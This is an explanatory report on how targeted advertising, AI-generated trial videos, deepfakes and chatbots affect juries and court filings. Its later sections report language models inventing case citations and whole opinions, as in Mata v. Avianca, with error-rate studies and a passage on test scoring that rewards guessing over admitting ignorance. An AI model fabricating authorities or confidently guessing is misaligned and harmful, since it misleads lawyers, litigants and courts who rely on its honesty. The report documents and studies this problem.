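The publisher was Metric Media, which runs more than 1,100 partisan websites that look like local news outlets. DeSmog's *Who's Funding This 'Newspaper' Mailed to Potential Jurors in Greenpeace's Trial?* traced a possible source of the money. Energy Transfer's chairman, Kelcy Warren, gave to a political committee, which two weeks later paid $250,000 for "media services" to a company that listed Metric Media's owner as a director. Energy Transfer's lawyer told the court there was no proof that the donation was connected to Metric Media, according to Buffalo's Fire.

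Whoever planned that mailing sent a printed newspaper to a whole county. With generative AI, they could write hundreds of versions for different groups, such as farmers, nurses or people who had complained online about the protests. Advertising platforms already test versions against one another automatically and show the more successful ones to more people.

Finding out what local people think used to require a survey, which a judge could forbid. In *Koch v. Koch Industries, Inc* (1998), the company commissioned an opinion poll shortly before a trial in Topeka, Kansas. The other side complained that the pollsters had surveyed Topeka residents. The company replied that the poll was meant to improve its advertising for farm products, and that it had not intended to poll anyone in the 17 counties that supplied jurors. Judge Crow accepted this explanation but barred both sides from polling anyone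 in those counties about the people or issues in the case. Online advertisers can learn from clicks and viewing times without asking anyone a question. But these measure attention, and an advertisement that people watch to the end may not make them favour the advertiser in court. To find out how its messages affected verdicts, a party would still have to test them on people acting as jurors.

Online advertising also wastes less money on people who will never serve. Meta spent nearly $700,000 on one of its television commercials, which got 6.5 million views across the country, at about 11 cents each. An online platform can limit an advertisement to one county and one age group, and some let the advertiser upload a list of names. Tailoring the message to each group may not make it much more convincing, since personalisation added less than a point in the political experiments. The bigger advantage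 is that the opposing lawyers may never see the advertisement, in which case they can't complain to the judge or ask prospective jurors about it.

Some litigants own the platforms. Eliasen's *Nineteen Eighty Fortnite* (2020) warned that companies such as Google and Facebook can adjust what each user sees while they are parties to major lawsuits. Elon Musk owns the social network X, and in April 2026 he was suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, before a jury in California. He posted a series of jabs at OpenAI's leaders there on the day the court chose the jury. The next day the judge asked both sides to control their "propensity to use social media to make things worse outside this courtroom", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Lectures Musk, Altman on Trading Social Media Barbs* (2026). She could respond because the posts were public. If a platform quietly changed how often prospective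 jurors saw such posts, only the platform would have the data to prove it.

### Free speech and the impartial jury

The First Amendment's protection of speech limits an American judge's power to stop a party's advertising. Courts presume that an order forbidding speech in advance, known as a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. In *Koch*, Crow wrote that a judge must weigh how much publicity there has been, whether milder measures would reduce its effects, and how well an order would prevent the harm. The milder measures include moving or postponing the trial, questioning potential jurors thoroughly (voir dire), instructing the jury firmly, and sequestering it.

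La Belle (2019), in *Influencing Juries in Litigation "Hot Spots"*, still argues for restricting image advertising, such as Samsung's rink, which builds goodwill and need not contain any argument about the case. She accepts that the Constitution protects this advertising, perhaps at the highest level when it is not purely commercial. But the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many federal civil cases, and she argues that image advertising threatens the jury's impartiality. She thinks courts should be able to prohibit it, or at least limit its effect through voir dire and discovery.

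In the Roundup case, Judge Smith would not assume that Monsanto intended to influence jurors, and she thought she could not stop a company from advertising a product it could still lawfully sell. In her view, the Pilliods had not shown an imminent threat to a fair trial or ruled out milder measures. She also reasoned that a ban on the parties would be one-sided, because law firms representing other Roundup plaintiffs could continue to advertise.

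In *Koch*, Crow did ban both sides from placing any advertisement likely to reach the 17 counties until the trial ended. The ban covered even advertisements for ordinary products, because he could not devise a narrower rule that would treat both sides equally. But both sides had largely agreed to a ban, so the order is weak support for imposing one on a company that objects. The order also bound only the parties and the organisations they controlled.

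A judge has more power over lawyers than over parties. Trager and colleagues argue that judges may forbid lawyers to advertise about their own cases, because the Supreme Court has allowed limits on lawyers' out-of-court statements that are likely to make a trial unfair. On that view, the judge in Trinidad could have ordered the pharmacists' lawyers to withdraw their commercials. Samsung and Monsanto have a stronger claim to speak because they are parties, and a publisher such as Metric Media has an even stronger claim because it is not involved in the case.

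The case against a ban depends on the milder measures working, and targeted advertising weakens several of them. Moving the trial defeats a local television campaign, but an online advertiser can switch to the new county in minutes. Voir dire reveals only what people remember and connect with the case. A Trinidad resident asked about Wal-Mart might not have thought to mention a commercial about a 1914 massacre. Questioning can also be brief. For a federal trial over social media addiction planned for June 2026, the judge allowed each side 15 minutes, according to the Daily Journal's *Court considers recording Zuckerberg testimony for future MDL cases* (2026).

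La Belle's proposal to use discovery looks easier to defend than a ban because it doesn't restrict anyone's speech. Greenpeace asked for such discovery to find out who was behind the North Dakota mailing. KVRR's *Judge denies Greenpeace request to investigate mailer critical of DAPL protests* reports that the judge took "an extremely dim view" of attempts to influence a jury panel, but refused the request because there was no evidence of a measurable effect on the jury pool. He thought only questionnaires and jury selection could reveal such an effect.

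Jury selection did identify one reader. Drilled's *SLAPPd 4* recounts that when Greenpeace's lawyer asked about the newspaper, a prospective juror pulled out a copy he had brought with him. He found it "kinda weird" to have received it but agreed with its criticism of the protests. The lawyer knew to ask because the mailing was already in the news. An advertisement that a few hundred people saw briefly on their phones would be unlikely to make the news or leave a juror with a copy. If judges require proof of an effect before they allow discovery, the campaigns that leave the least trace will be the hardest to investigate.

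### Limits on researching jurors

A party needs information about individual jurors to tailor messages to them, and Meta may already hold years of data on many of the people a court summons. In April 2026, a federal judge in California barred Meta and other social media companies from using internal data or other non-public information to investigate potential jurors in the June trial (Atkins, 2026, *Meta, Others Can't Look At Internal Data To Probe Jury Pool*). The companies did not contest the request, and each promised not to use such data, so the order leaves open whether a judge could impose the limit on a company that opposed it. The order also concerns investigating jurors, not choosing what they see.

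American lawyers may generally read prospective jurors' public posts as long as they do not contact the jurors. Judges disagree about what counts as contact. In October 2025, Judge William Orrick fined the law firm Alston & Bird $10,000 after an investigator working for its jury consultant looked up a prospective juror on LinkedIn. The site automatically notified the person, and Orrick's standing order had prohibited LinkedIn searches because of such notifications. The firm reported the breach itself, and Orrick warned that future penalties could be higher, according to Daily Journal's *Judge fines Alston & Bird $10,000 for LinkedIn research on prospective juror* (2025).

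The American Bar Association is more lenient. According to *Social Media Research On Prospective Jurors* (Hayes-Williams, 2026), it treats an automatic notification as improper contact only if the notification identifies the lawyer to the juror. New York City's bar association is closer to Orrick's position. Hayes-Williams, who writes for an agency that supplies expert witnesses, worries that strict limits will prevent lawyers from discovering biased jurors, and asks why AI should not summarise prospective jurors' posts as it can summarise politicians'. The ban on contact also covers lawyers' AI tools, so a lawyer could not have a chatbot start a conversation with a juror. But a tool that only reads public posts can build a profile in minutes without breaking the usual rule.

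Some judges withhold jurors' names altogether. To protect jurors from harassment, Judge Lewis Kaplan kept them anonymous, even to the parties' lawyers, in the two trials of E. Jean Carroll's claims against Donald Trump in 2023 and 2024. Anonymity also prevents a party from targeting jurors by name, but it makes their answers in voir dire harder to check, and a party can still advertise to the whole district.

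## What AI-made content about trials do prospective jurors see, and can courts undo its effect?

Most AI-made content about trials appears to come from people with no stake in the verdict. They want views, because YouTube shares advertising income with popular channels. But their videos can expose future jurors to false claims about a defendant or a witness, and judges have to deal with those claims using methods developed for newspapers and television.

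### Videos made for advertising income

The best-documented example concerns the musician Sean "Diddy" Combs, whom a federal jury in New York tried in 2025 on charges including racketeering and sex trafficking. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, identified 26 YouTube channels that mixed false claims with AI-generated material about the case. Over 12 months, their roughly 900 videos about Combs drew nearly 70 million views.

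One of the channels, Pak Gov Update, had previously covered public pensions in Pakistan, and its most popular video had 18,000 views. After it switched to Combs, a nearly 30-minute video that combined television news clips and other footage with AI-voiced narration reached 113,000 views. Its thumbnail showed the rapper Jay-Z in tears above the words "I WILL BE DEAD SOON", which he never said.

According to Creative Collaboration's *AI-made Diddy trial videos are exploding on YouTube* (2025), most of the videos recycled trial images or local news coverage, and only a few used fully faked footage. The false claims were often in the thumbnail, so a person could read one while scrolling, without adding to the view count.

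Wanner Aarts, who makes AI-generated videos for YouTube, told the Guardian that starting a channel about Sean "Diddy" Combs was probably the second-fastest way to make $50,000, after dealing drugs. One channel had made embroidery videos for Brazilians before it switched to Combs. Silverman (2025), in *How repurposed YouTube channels spread misinformation and undermine platform integrity*, could not tell whether such channels had new owners or their existing owners had changed topics to make money. Nothing in this reporting connects a channel to Combs, the prosecutors or anyone suing him. But people buy and sell established YouTube channels, so a litigant could acquire one along with its audience, and its videos would look much like those on other channels.

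YouTube removed 16 of the channels and stopped several others from earning money, but by then the jury was already deliberating. Its spokesman said the removed channels had broken its terms of service and spam policies, according to The Star's *AI videos push Combs trial misinformation, researchers say*. Spam rules target mass production and deception about who is posting, so they might not catch a party that paid for three or four well-made videos.

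Indicator later counted 24 channels that mainly or only posted AI-generated courtroom, legal or police-camera scenes, with more than 1.7 billion views between them. It also found two channels showing a synthetic Jack Smith, the former special counsel who prosecuted Donald Trump, reading scripts about legal trouble awaiting Trump and his allies. Those videos had recently drawn more than a million views. Some channels in this niche labelled their videos as synthetic, but others did so inconsistently or not at all.

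Many of the videos show invented cases. Courthouse News Service's *Generative justice* (2026) describes one in which a judge sentences a giant man bound to a chair to 6,700 years in prison. Such a video cannot prejudice jurors against a particular real defendant, but it could shape what they expect of defendants and judges in general. Edward Delp, a Purdue University professor who studies media forensics, thinks people will believe these videos even when they are labeled as AI-made. No experiment appears to have measured the videos' effect on verdicts.

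View counts are a poor measure of how many jurors saw anything. Even if every view of the Combs videos had come from the United States, that would be one view for every five residents over a year, and many viewers probably watched several. Nobody has published figures for the counties that supplied the jury. People also spread falsehoods about the trial by simpler means. PolitiFact (2025) checked a post on X, which anyone could have written without AI, claiming that a witness had linked Barack Obama to Combs's drug runner. The witness had not said this, but the post had over a million views within two days.

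### Fake accounts around trials

A hidden campaign could also use fake accounts to make one view of a case look popular. Most figures on this tactic come from Cyabra, a company that sells tools for detecting such accounts. Cyabra concluded that nearly one in three accounts discussing the trial of Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's former president, were fake, and that their activity surged at decisive moments. Brazil's Supreme Court decided that case in 2025 without a jury, so the accounts could have pressured the court or the public, but not jurors.

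Cyabra's estimates of fake activity around Trump's 2024 criminal trial in New York depend on what the company counts. GZERO Media's *Battle of the bots*, produced with Cyabra, attributed 17 per cent of 22,000 pieces of trial-related content to fake accounts. On its own website, Cyabra said fake profiles made up 25 per cent of the conversation after the guilty verdict. Neither figure shows who ran the accounts or whether they used AI.

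Lawsuits contain more specific accusations, but these are not findings. In *Lively v. Wayfarer* (2026), the actor Blake Lively alleged that her co-star and director Justin Baldoni and his associates hired a consultant, Jed Wallace, to help manipulate social media against her. The judge dismissed her claim against Wallace because she had not shown enough connection between him and New York, IBTimes UK reports. That ruling did not decide whether the accusation was true. In April 2026 the judge dismissed 10 of her 13 claims but let the retaliation claims go forward, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blake Lively-Justin Baldoni Case Is an Employer Cautionary Tale* (2026). The two sides gave notice of a settlement in May, so no jury decided whether the campaign had happened. Lively also alleged damage to her reputation, not an attempt to influence jurors.

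### Deepfaked judges and courtroom cameras

Synthetic videos depict judges too. In May 2026, Judge Jesse Furman of Manhattan's federal court sentenced private equity businessman Michael Castillero to 11 years in prison for fraud. The same day, X user Terry Newsome posted an AI-generated video of Furman as a Nazi imprisoning Castillero "for being a Republican", according to ABA Journal's *AI video mocks federal judge who is leading efforts to combat deepfakes*. Furman chairs the committee drafting federal evidence rules on deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic recordings of real people. He disclosed the video at a meeting on 4 June (Overley, 2026, *Deepfake Mocks Judge Spearheading Judiciary Deepfake Rule*).

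Furman had already passed sentence, so the video could not have changed it, and the Nazi costume makes the video look more like an abusive cartoon than a forgery. A plainer fake could do more damage. If a video appeared to show a judge telling a friend before trial that the defendant was guilty, the defence might ask the judge to step aside, and prospective jurors might think they knew the judge's view.

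That same month, the federal judiciary cited deepfakes as a reason to keep cameras out of its courtrooms. Robert Conrad, secretary of its policymaking body, the Judicial Conference, wrote to the Senate that fake proceedings could harm witnesses, help criminals commit fraud and "inflame an already threatening environment to judges and their families". He opposed two bills, described in ABA Journal's *Federal judiciary raises concerns over deepfakes when opposing courtroom cameras*. One would let federal judges decide whether to allow cameras, and the other would require the Supreme Court to televise its public sessions unless a majority of the justices found that this would violate someone's due process rights. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved both on 18 June, according to Bublé (2026), *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras*.

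Opposition to cameras in courtrooms predates the argument about deepfakes. Fix the Court (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bills, noted that lawmakers had introduced similar bills in a dozen Congresses over two decades. The group disputed Conrad's claim that cameras would be expensive and said judges could order operators not to film jurors or witnesses, but it did not address deepfakes.

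The Combs trial suggests that banning cameras offers limited protection. Federal rules kept cameras out of that courtroom, but people still made some 900 videos about the trial using news clips, stock images and invented quotations. An official recording would let viewers check what a witness said, but it would also give commentators more material. In Utah, lawyers for Tyler Robinson, who is accused of murdering the political activist Charlie Kirk, asked a state judge to ban cameras. A trial consultant testified that some sensational commentary "would not exist without the livestream" (ABA Journal, *Judge in Charlie Kirk case won't ban cameras from courtroom*, 2026). The judge, Tony Graf, refused a blanket ban and kept deciding requests from news stations one at a time (Schoenbaum and Brown, *Judge won't ban courtroom cameras in Charlie Kirk murder trial*, 2026). In an earlier ruling in the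 case, which WRGA News covered, Graf had pointed to detailed questionnaires and thorough voir dire as the established ways to protect a fair trial.

### How much does publicity change verdicts?

Psychologists have studied pretrial publicity for decades, mostly in criminal cases. In a typical experiment, some participants read news stories about a defendant and others read unrelated stories. Everyone then watches the same trial, usually on video, and gives a verdict.

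The best-known summary is a 1999 meta-analysis by Nancy Steblay and colleagues, which pooled 44 tests with 5,755 participants. The average correlation between negative publicity and judging the defendant guilty was 0.16. If half of all jurors voted to convict, this correlation would mean that about 58 per cent of those who had seen the publicity did so, compared with 42 per cent of those who hadn't. The Jury Expert (2014) relied on this analysis when it advised trial lawyers that publicity can bias a jury.

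Pretrial publicity can also help a defendant. *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, which pooled 98 effects, linked favourable stories to lower ratings of guilt. The size of the effect varied with the type of crime, whether the case was real, and whether the researchers measured individual jurors or whole juries. In an experiment reported in *Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity* (Ruva, Guenther and Yarbrough, 2011), articles that favoured the defendant and articles that did the opposite both changed verdicts in a trial that participants watched a week later. They also changed how credible the defendant seemed, so jurors may have interpreted the same testimony differently depending on what they had read.

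Jon Bruschke, a communications scholar, thinks researchers have massively overstated the effect of pretrial publicity, according to Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury’s Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*. In a 1999 study of federal murder trials, he and William Loges found no simple link between newspaper coverage and conviction rates. Real trials last longer than experiments and give jurors more evidence to weigh against what they have read. But notorious defendants may have better lawyers, which could hide an effect of publicity in court statistics. *Examining pretrial publicity in a shadow jury paradigm* (2014) came closer to real conditions by having participants follow a real trial as if they were on the jury, and the influence of publicity persisted.

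All this research used real or imitation news coverage. A fake thumbnail glimpsed for a second should have less influence than an article read with care, but dozens of videos over several months might have more. Nobody can work out from these experiments how many votes 70 million views would change.

### Instructions, delay and deliberation

The simplest remedy is to tell jurors to ignore what they have seen. In a 1990 experiment by Geoffrey Kramer, Norbert Kerr and John Carroll, such instructions did not reduce the effect of publicity. *Trial by Tabloid* (2022) tested an educational video about implicit bias, shown just before a murder trial and an average of nine days after participants read about the case. Those who had read the publicity were more likely to convict, whether or not they had seen the video.

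Delay had mixed results. Kramer and his colleagues compared factual publicity, which contained incriminating information about the defendant, with emotional publicity, which aroused anger without proving anything. A delay of several days removed the effect of the factual publicity but not of the emotional publicity. In Steblay's meta-analysis, publicity had larger effects in studies with a longer gap between the publicity and the verdict. Over a longer gap, people may forget where they learned something but still remember it. Online videos also stay available, and a platform can start recommending them again when the new trial date brings the case back into the news.

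Whether deliberation helps seems to depend on the jurors. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes a mock murder trial in which hostile coverage led more individuals to vote guilty, but the difference largely disappeared after they deliberated. Kramer's team found instead that deliberation strengthened the bias.

Later work tried to explain the conflict by controlling what each member of a jury had read. In *Keep Your Bias to Yourself*, Ruva and Guenther (2017) assigned 648 mock jurors to juries that had all seen the same kind of publicity or to juries that mixed different kinds. Deliberation could spread bias, but combining jurors who had read opposing stories reduced it. In a 2020 study by Ruva and Coy (summarised in *Bias in the eye of the beholder*), jurors who had read stories hostile to the prosecution passed their bias on to jurors who had read none.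 Jurors who had read stories against the defendant became more lenient after discussion and ended up close to jurors who had read none.

Personalised feeds make it more likely that jurors have seen different content before the trial. That could help if their biases conflict, since one juror may challenge another's false claim. But if one juror has watched hours of videos about the case and the others know nothing about it, they may have no basis for correcting what that juror tells them.

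### Why a juror's assurance is weak evidence

American judges therefore rely heavily on voir dire, and often on asking prospective jurors whether they can be fair. *Pretrial Publicity's Effects on Jurors' and Judges' Decisions* (2024) observes that many jurors believe they can ignore what they have read and many judges believe they can undo its effect, but that both are usually wrong. Temple Law's *Your Bias Is Rubbing Off on Me* (2019) draws a similar lesson for trial lawyers from Ruva and Coy's study.

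Jurors can honestly misjudge whether publicity has influenced them. To answer correctly, they would have to know how they would have judged the evidence without it, which nobody can observe in themselves. They may also misremember a claim from a video as testimony. Admitting to prejudice in front of a judge is embarrassing, which encourages jurors to deny it. In a 1991 study of voir dire, Kerr and colleagues found that questioning did little to separate the mock jurors whom publicity had influenced from the rest. In *Effects of Pretrial Publicity on Jurors*, a 1994 review of the wider research, Kerr adds that judges and lawyers who think publicity rarely matters base that view mainly on personal experience and anecdote.

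The Constitution nevertheless lets judges accept these assurances. In *Mu'Min v. Virginia* (1991), eight of the twelve jurors who convicted a prisoner of murder had heard or read about the case. The trial judge asked whether they could be impartial but refused to ask what they had learned. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. It accepted that asking jurors what they had learned might be useful but held that the Constitution does not require it.

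*Skilling v. United States* (2010) involved a more careful process. Jeffrey Skilling, a former chief executive of the energy company Enron, argued that he could not get a fair trial in Houston, where the company's collapse had put thousands of people out of work. The judge sent prospective jurors a 77-question form, removed many because of their answers, and then questioned the rest individually. Selection in court took about five hours. The Supreme Court found the process adequate, noting that the jury had acquitted Skilling on nine counts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, thought the judge had trusted jurors' promises of fairness too readily. Under both decisions, judges have wide freedom to ask detailed questions but little constitutional duty to do so.

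Moving the trial avoids the need to trust individual jurors' assurances that they can be impartial, but judges seldom do it. In *The media's impact on the right to a fair trial*, Bakhshay and Haney (2018) found that coverage of death penalty cases was highly negative and sensational.

### Asking about a personal feed

Content questions work best when the lawyers know what the public has seen. If the local paper has reported a confession that the jury will not hear about, the judge can question each prospective juror about it privately so the others don't learn of it. With personalised feeds, the lawyers often don't know what people have seen, and a juror may not remember a video's title, who made it or whether it was real. Naming a false claim in a question could also teach it to someone who had missed it.

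Open questions avoid some of these problems. A court can use a questionnaire to ask prospective jurors to write down everything they believe about the case, where they get their news, whether they watch videos about trials, and whom they expect to testify. A prospective juror in the Combs case who expected Jay-Z to testify might have got that idea from a fake video thumbnail, and would have revealed the expectation without anyone mentioning the video. False claims are useful here because they can't have come from accurate reports.

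A court could also ask people to search their viewing history for the parties' names before filling in the form. That would help their memory, but it would intrude on their privacy and miss videos they scrolled past, and it might lead them to watch something again. Researchers have not shown that any of these questions identifies jurors whom AI-made content has influenced. Questionnaires can also favour the party with more money to investigate the answers. In an ordinary civil case, such as the claim over the space heater, a few open questions would probably be enough, because few people will have seen anything about the dispute.

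### Jurors who ask a chatbot

Jury selection cannot screen out what jurors look up afterwards. In a 2010 survey of English jurors, the legal scholar Cheryl Thomas found that 12 per cent of those in high-profile cases admitted searching for information about their case online. The true share may have been higher, since some jurors may not have wanted to admit misconduct. No comparable figure seems to exist for chatbots, but a juror can now describe the evidence to one and ask who should win.

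A chatbot could mislead the juror by explaining negligence using another state's law, repeating something the judge has excluded, or inventing a fact. Its answer would also depend on the juror's summary of the evidence, so a juror who leaned towards the heater company might describe its case more fully and get an answer that seemed to confirm that view. Neither side could correct the mistake. In experiments, conversation with a single AI adviser misled people more than a debate did, but those advisers, unlike an ordinary chatbot, had instructions to argue for one answer. A party could also try to influence chatbots by publishing web pages for them to find, though there is no documented case of a litigant doing this to reach jurors.

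American judges' usual ban on Internet research covers chatbots even if it does not name them. Model instructions that a committee of the federal judiciary issued in 2020 also warn jurors that people, and even foreign governments, may try to manipulate them through fake accounts and targeted advertising. In England, it has been a crime since 2015 for a juror to deliberately research a case during the trial, punishable by up to two years in prison.

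Enforcement depends largely on jurors reporting themselves or one another, because they consult chatbots on their private phones. A judge who learns of it can question the jurors, replace one of them or declare a mistrial, which means starting again with a new jury. Some jurors consult a chatbot because they do not understand a legal term. Judges can reduce that temptation by giving jurors written instructions in plain language and answering their questions in front of both sides. An explicit warning that the ban on research includes chatbots and AI summaries in search results would cost nothing, and would reach jurors who do not think of asking a chatbot as research.

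## How do fabricated citations get into court filings, and how common are they?

Unlike jurors, lawyers and litigants are allowed to use a chatbot to prepare what they file. If they don't check its answer, they can end up signing and filing invented citations. False citations were rare before people began drafting with language models, but they did occur. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points to a federal court that was dealing with one in 2009.

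### Mata v. Avianca

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) made the problem famous. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York over an injury on a flight. Avianca asked the judge to dismiss the claim as too late, because an international treaty gives passengers two years to sue. Mata's lawyers wanted precedent for arguing that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that deadline. Their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases, so they asked ChatGPT.

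Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When Avianca and the judge questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what looked like copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had also written these opinions, which cited more cases that did not exist. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the main public database of such decisions, records that Judge P. Kevin Castel found the lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty. It also lists a few earlier incidents. In May 2023, for example, an appeal court in Western Australia noticed that a man without a lawyer had relied on fictitious authorities.

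Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his order and marked it as not to be cited. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal research services, then copied its full text into their databases, with links to the other fake cases it cited. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that both services removed the text within days. Only one other court has cited *Varghese* since, while disciplining a lawyer.

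### How a model invents a case

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text. Unless someone has connected it to a database, it has no list of real cases to consult. It has learned patterns from its training text, including the rigid format of American case citations: two names, a volume number, the abbreviated title of a series of law reports, a page number, a court and a year.

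Suppose a lawyer asks a model for a decision on whether an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing. In the training text, statements of law usually come with citations, so the model starts to write one. A passenger's surname followed by the name of an airline makes a likely title. A federal appeals court is a likely source, so the model names a series of reports that fits that court and adds a plausible volume and page number. Each part fits the parts before it, but nothing in this process checks whether the case exists. If the lawyer asks for a quotation, the model continues in the style of a judge. It generates a whole opinion in the same way, so the copies in *Mata* could not show that the cases were real.

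Models usually get famous cases right because thousands of documents repeat the same citation, but an ordinary decision may appear in the training text once or not at all. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the sources that models named in their exam answers and found that 66.9 per cent of the precedents were false, against 14.8 per cent of the references to legislation. The difference fits this explanation, since lawyers cite the same articles of a code constantly and most precedents far less often.

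Training also rewards guessing. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) draws on Kalai and colleagues' explanation that many tests of AI give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost the model *k* points, guessing would raise its average score only when its chance of being right was above *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of ten points, the model would need to be about 91 per cent sure. A lawyer would want something like that threshold, because one false citation can do far more harm than a gap that the lawyer has to research.

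*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests that people without legal training could receive more fabrications because they describe their problems in everyday terms, and that a model may build its answer on a user's mistaken idea of the law. This is plausible but has not been measured.

### Tools that search real cases

Legal research companies try to prevent fabrication with a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The tool searches a database for relevant judgments and prompts the model to answer from extracts of them. The model can then copy a real case's name instead of making one up. But the search may return the wrong case or one that a higher court has overturned, and the model can still misdescribe a real judgment.

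Magesh and colleagues published the best-known test of these products in 2025, using 2024 versions. The tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of queries, although their makers had advertised some as free of such errors, usually called hallucinations. General-purpose models without a legal database did worse in an earlier study of questions about federal cases, with error rates from 58 per cent for GPT-4 to 88 per cent for Llama 2. Developers have since replaced all of these systems.

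Newer tests show large but uneven improvements. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of the model behind ChatGPT's free version and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25 per cent were fake with GPT-3.5, the earliest model. The share fell to 1.23 per cent with the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. OpenAI has released newer models since.

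Even a low error rate can put fake citations in many briefs. If each citation had an independent 1.23 per cent chance of being fake, about 22 per cent of briefs with 20 citations would contain at least one. With a 6.57 per cent chance, about 74 per cent would. In practice, errors probably cluster in difficult briefs, which would leave more of the others without any. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document and choose less famous ones, so a reader has more to check and is less likely to recognise a fake.

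In Demir's test, from October 2026, each model read a passage from a real judgment that cited a case, then chose from a list what the cited case had decided. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right answer with a wrong one and made "none of these" the correct choice. These questions resemble a search that has failed to find the right authority, and the six text-generating models picked one of the wrong answers in 38 to 86 per cent of them. Most of the models were small and cheap, and Demir ran them with little reasoning, so the strongest models might do considerably better.

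Some lawyers also misunderstand what their software does. Brinsa, in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, reports that State Farm's outside lawyers admitted citing non-existent authorities in eight filings. The lawyer who had used AI explained that she thought the tool searched Westlaw and checked its own citations, but it did neither. Lawyers can also pick up fabricated citations without opening a chatbot. In England, a senior prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent to the High Court that reportedly came from an AI-generated answer to an ordinary internet search, according to a Guardian account quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

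### A brief that looked ordinary

The fake cases in *Mata* concerned an unusual legal question, which gave the other side a reason to look them up. An Arizona brief from May 2025 gave readers less reason to be suspicious because it was filed in a routine kind of appeal. A lawyer was asking a federal court to overturn the denial of Argelia Mavy's claim for Social Security disability benefits.

The brief cited *Brown v. Colvin*, *Wofford v. Berryhill* and *Hobbs v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration*, none of which existed, Cronkite News (2025) reported. Many real cases have similar names, because people who bring Social Security appeals sue the head of the agency, and Carolyn Colvin and Nancy Berryhill both led it. Each of the three citations also had a case number and the initials of a real Arizona judge. Judge Alison Bachus found that 12 of the brief's 19 citations were "fabricated,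 misleading, or unsupported".

The agency filed its response on 12 June. The court discovered the false citations later, during its own review of the brief, according to the order in *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security*. On 22 July it told Mavy's lawyer to explain them, and she blamed the attorney she had assigned to prepare the brief. PPC Land's *Arizona court sanctions lawyer for AI-generated false citations* reports that Judge Bachus removed the brief from the case. This left Mavy without the main written argument for her appeal.

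Only some of the 12 bad citations were to imaginary cases, and this mix of errors has become common. Calvert (2026) reports in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. By Demir's count, 933 of the 2,203 matters then in Charlotin's database involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for. Examples that Liu and colleagues took from American filings show why some errors take longer to find than others.

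| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | *Graham v. Nyquist* (1974) | Search for the case |
| The name and the reference number belong to different cases | A reference for *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* that leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Look up the number and compare the names |
| The quotation is invented | A line about punishing bad-faith litigation, attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* | Search the judgment for the words |
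| A real case does not support the point | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a rule about defamation that it does not contain | Read the judgment |

The strongest models also make mistakes that no search will reveal. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tests in which these models gave up points their client could have contested or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. An opponent would have no reason to complain about either mistake.

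### How many cases are there?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started a database of such cases in April 2025 because he could find little data on the problem. A month later, it held 116 cases from 12 countries (Willison, 2025). By late December, it held about 712, some 90 per cent of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). The total was more than 1,300 in April 2026 (heise online, *AI hallucinations in court*) and 2,334 on 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

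The problem may have peaked. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

But the recent quarters are probably incomplete. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database had about 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have found more than 200 older cases afterwards. If he finds decisions from the summer and autumn of 2026 at a similar rate, much of the decline could disappear.

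Self-represented litigants account for most of the cases. The table compares figures from Cronkite News with a worldwide count from April 2026 in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) and a British collection described in Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). The remaining cases involve judges, experts or people whose role was mixed or unclear.

| Count | Cases | Self-represented | Lawyers |
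|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 2025 (Cronkite News) | 324 | 58% | 40% |
| Worldwide, April 2026 (*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*) | 1,345 | 60% | 38% |
| United Kingdom, October 2026 (Lee) | 100 | 64% | 18% |

Lee, a barrister, includes suspected and disputed incidents, so his figures are not strictly comparable with the others. Employment tribunals, where many people appear without a lawyer, account for 24 of his 100 entries.

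American courts accounted for about two-thirds of the worldwide cases in October 2025 and about 60 per cent in April 2026. This is partly because American court records are easier to search, as Charlotin acknowledges. American lawyers also argue largely from precedent, so they cite more cases, and have more chances to get one wrong, than lawyers in countries that rely mainly on codes. Lawyers from those countries make citation errors too. *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a submission to the European Court of Human Rights that was full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes.

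### What the count leaves out

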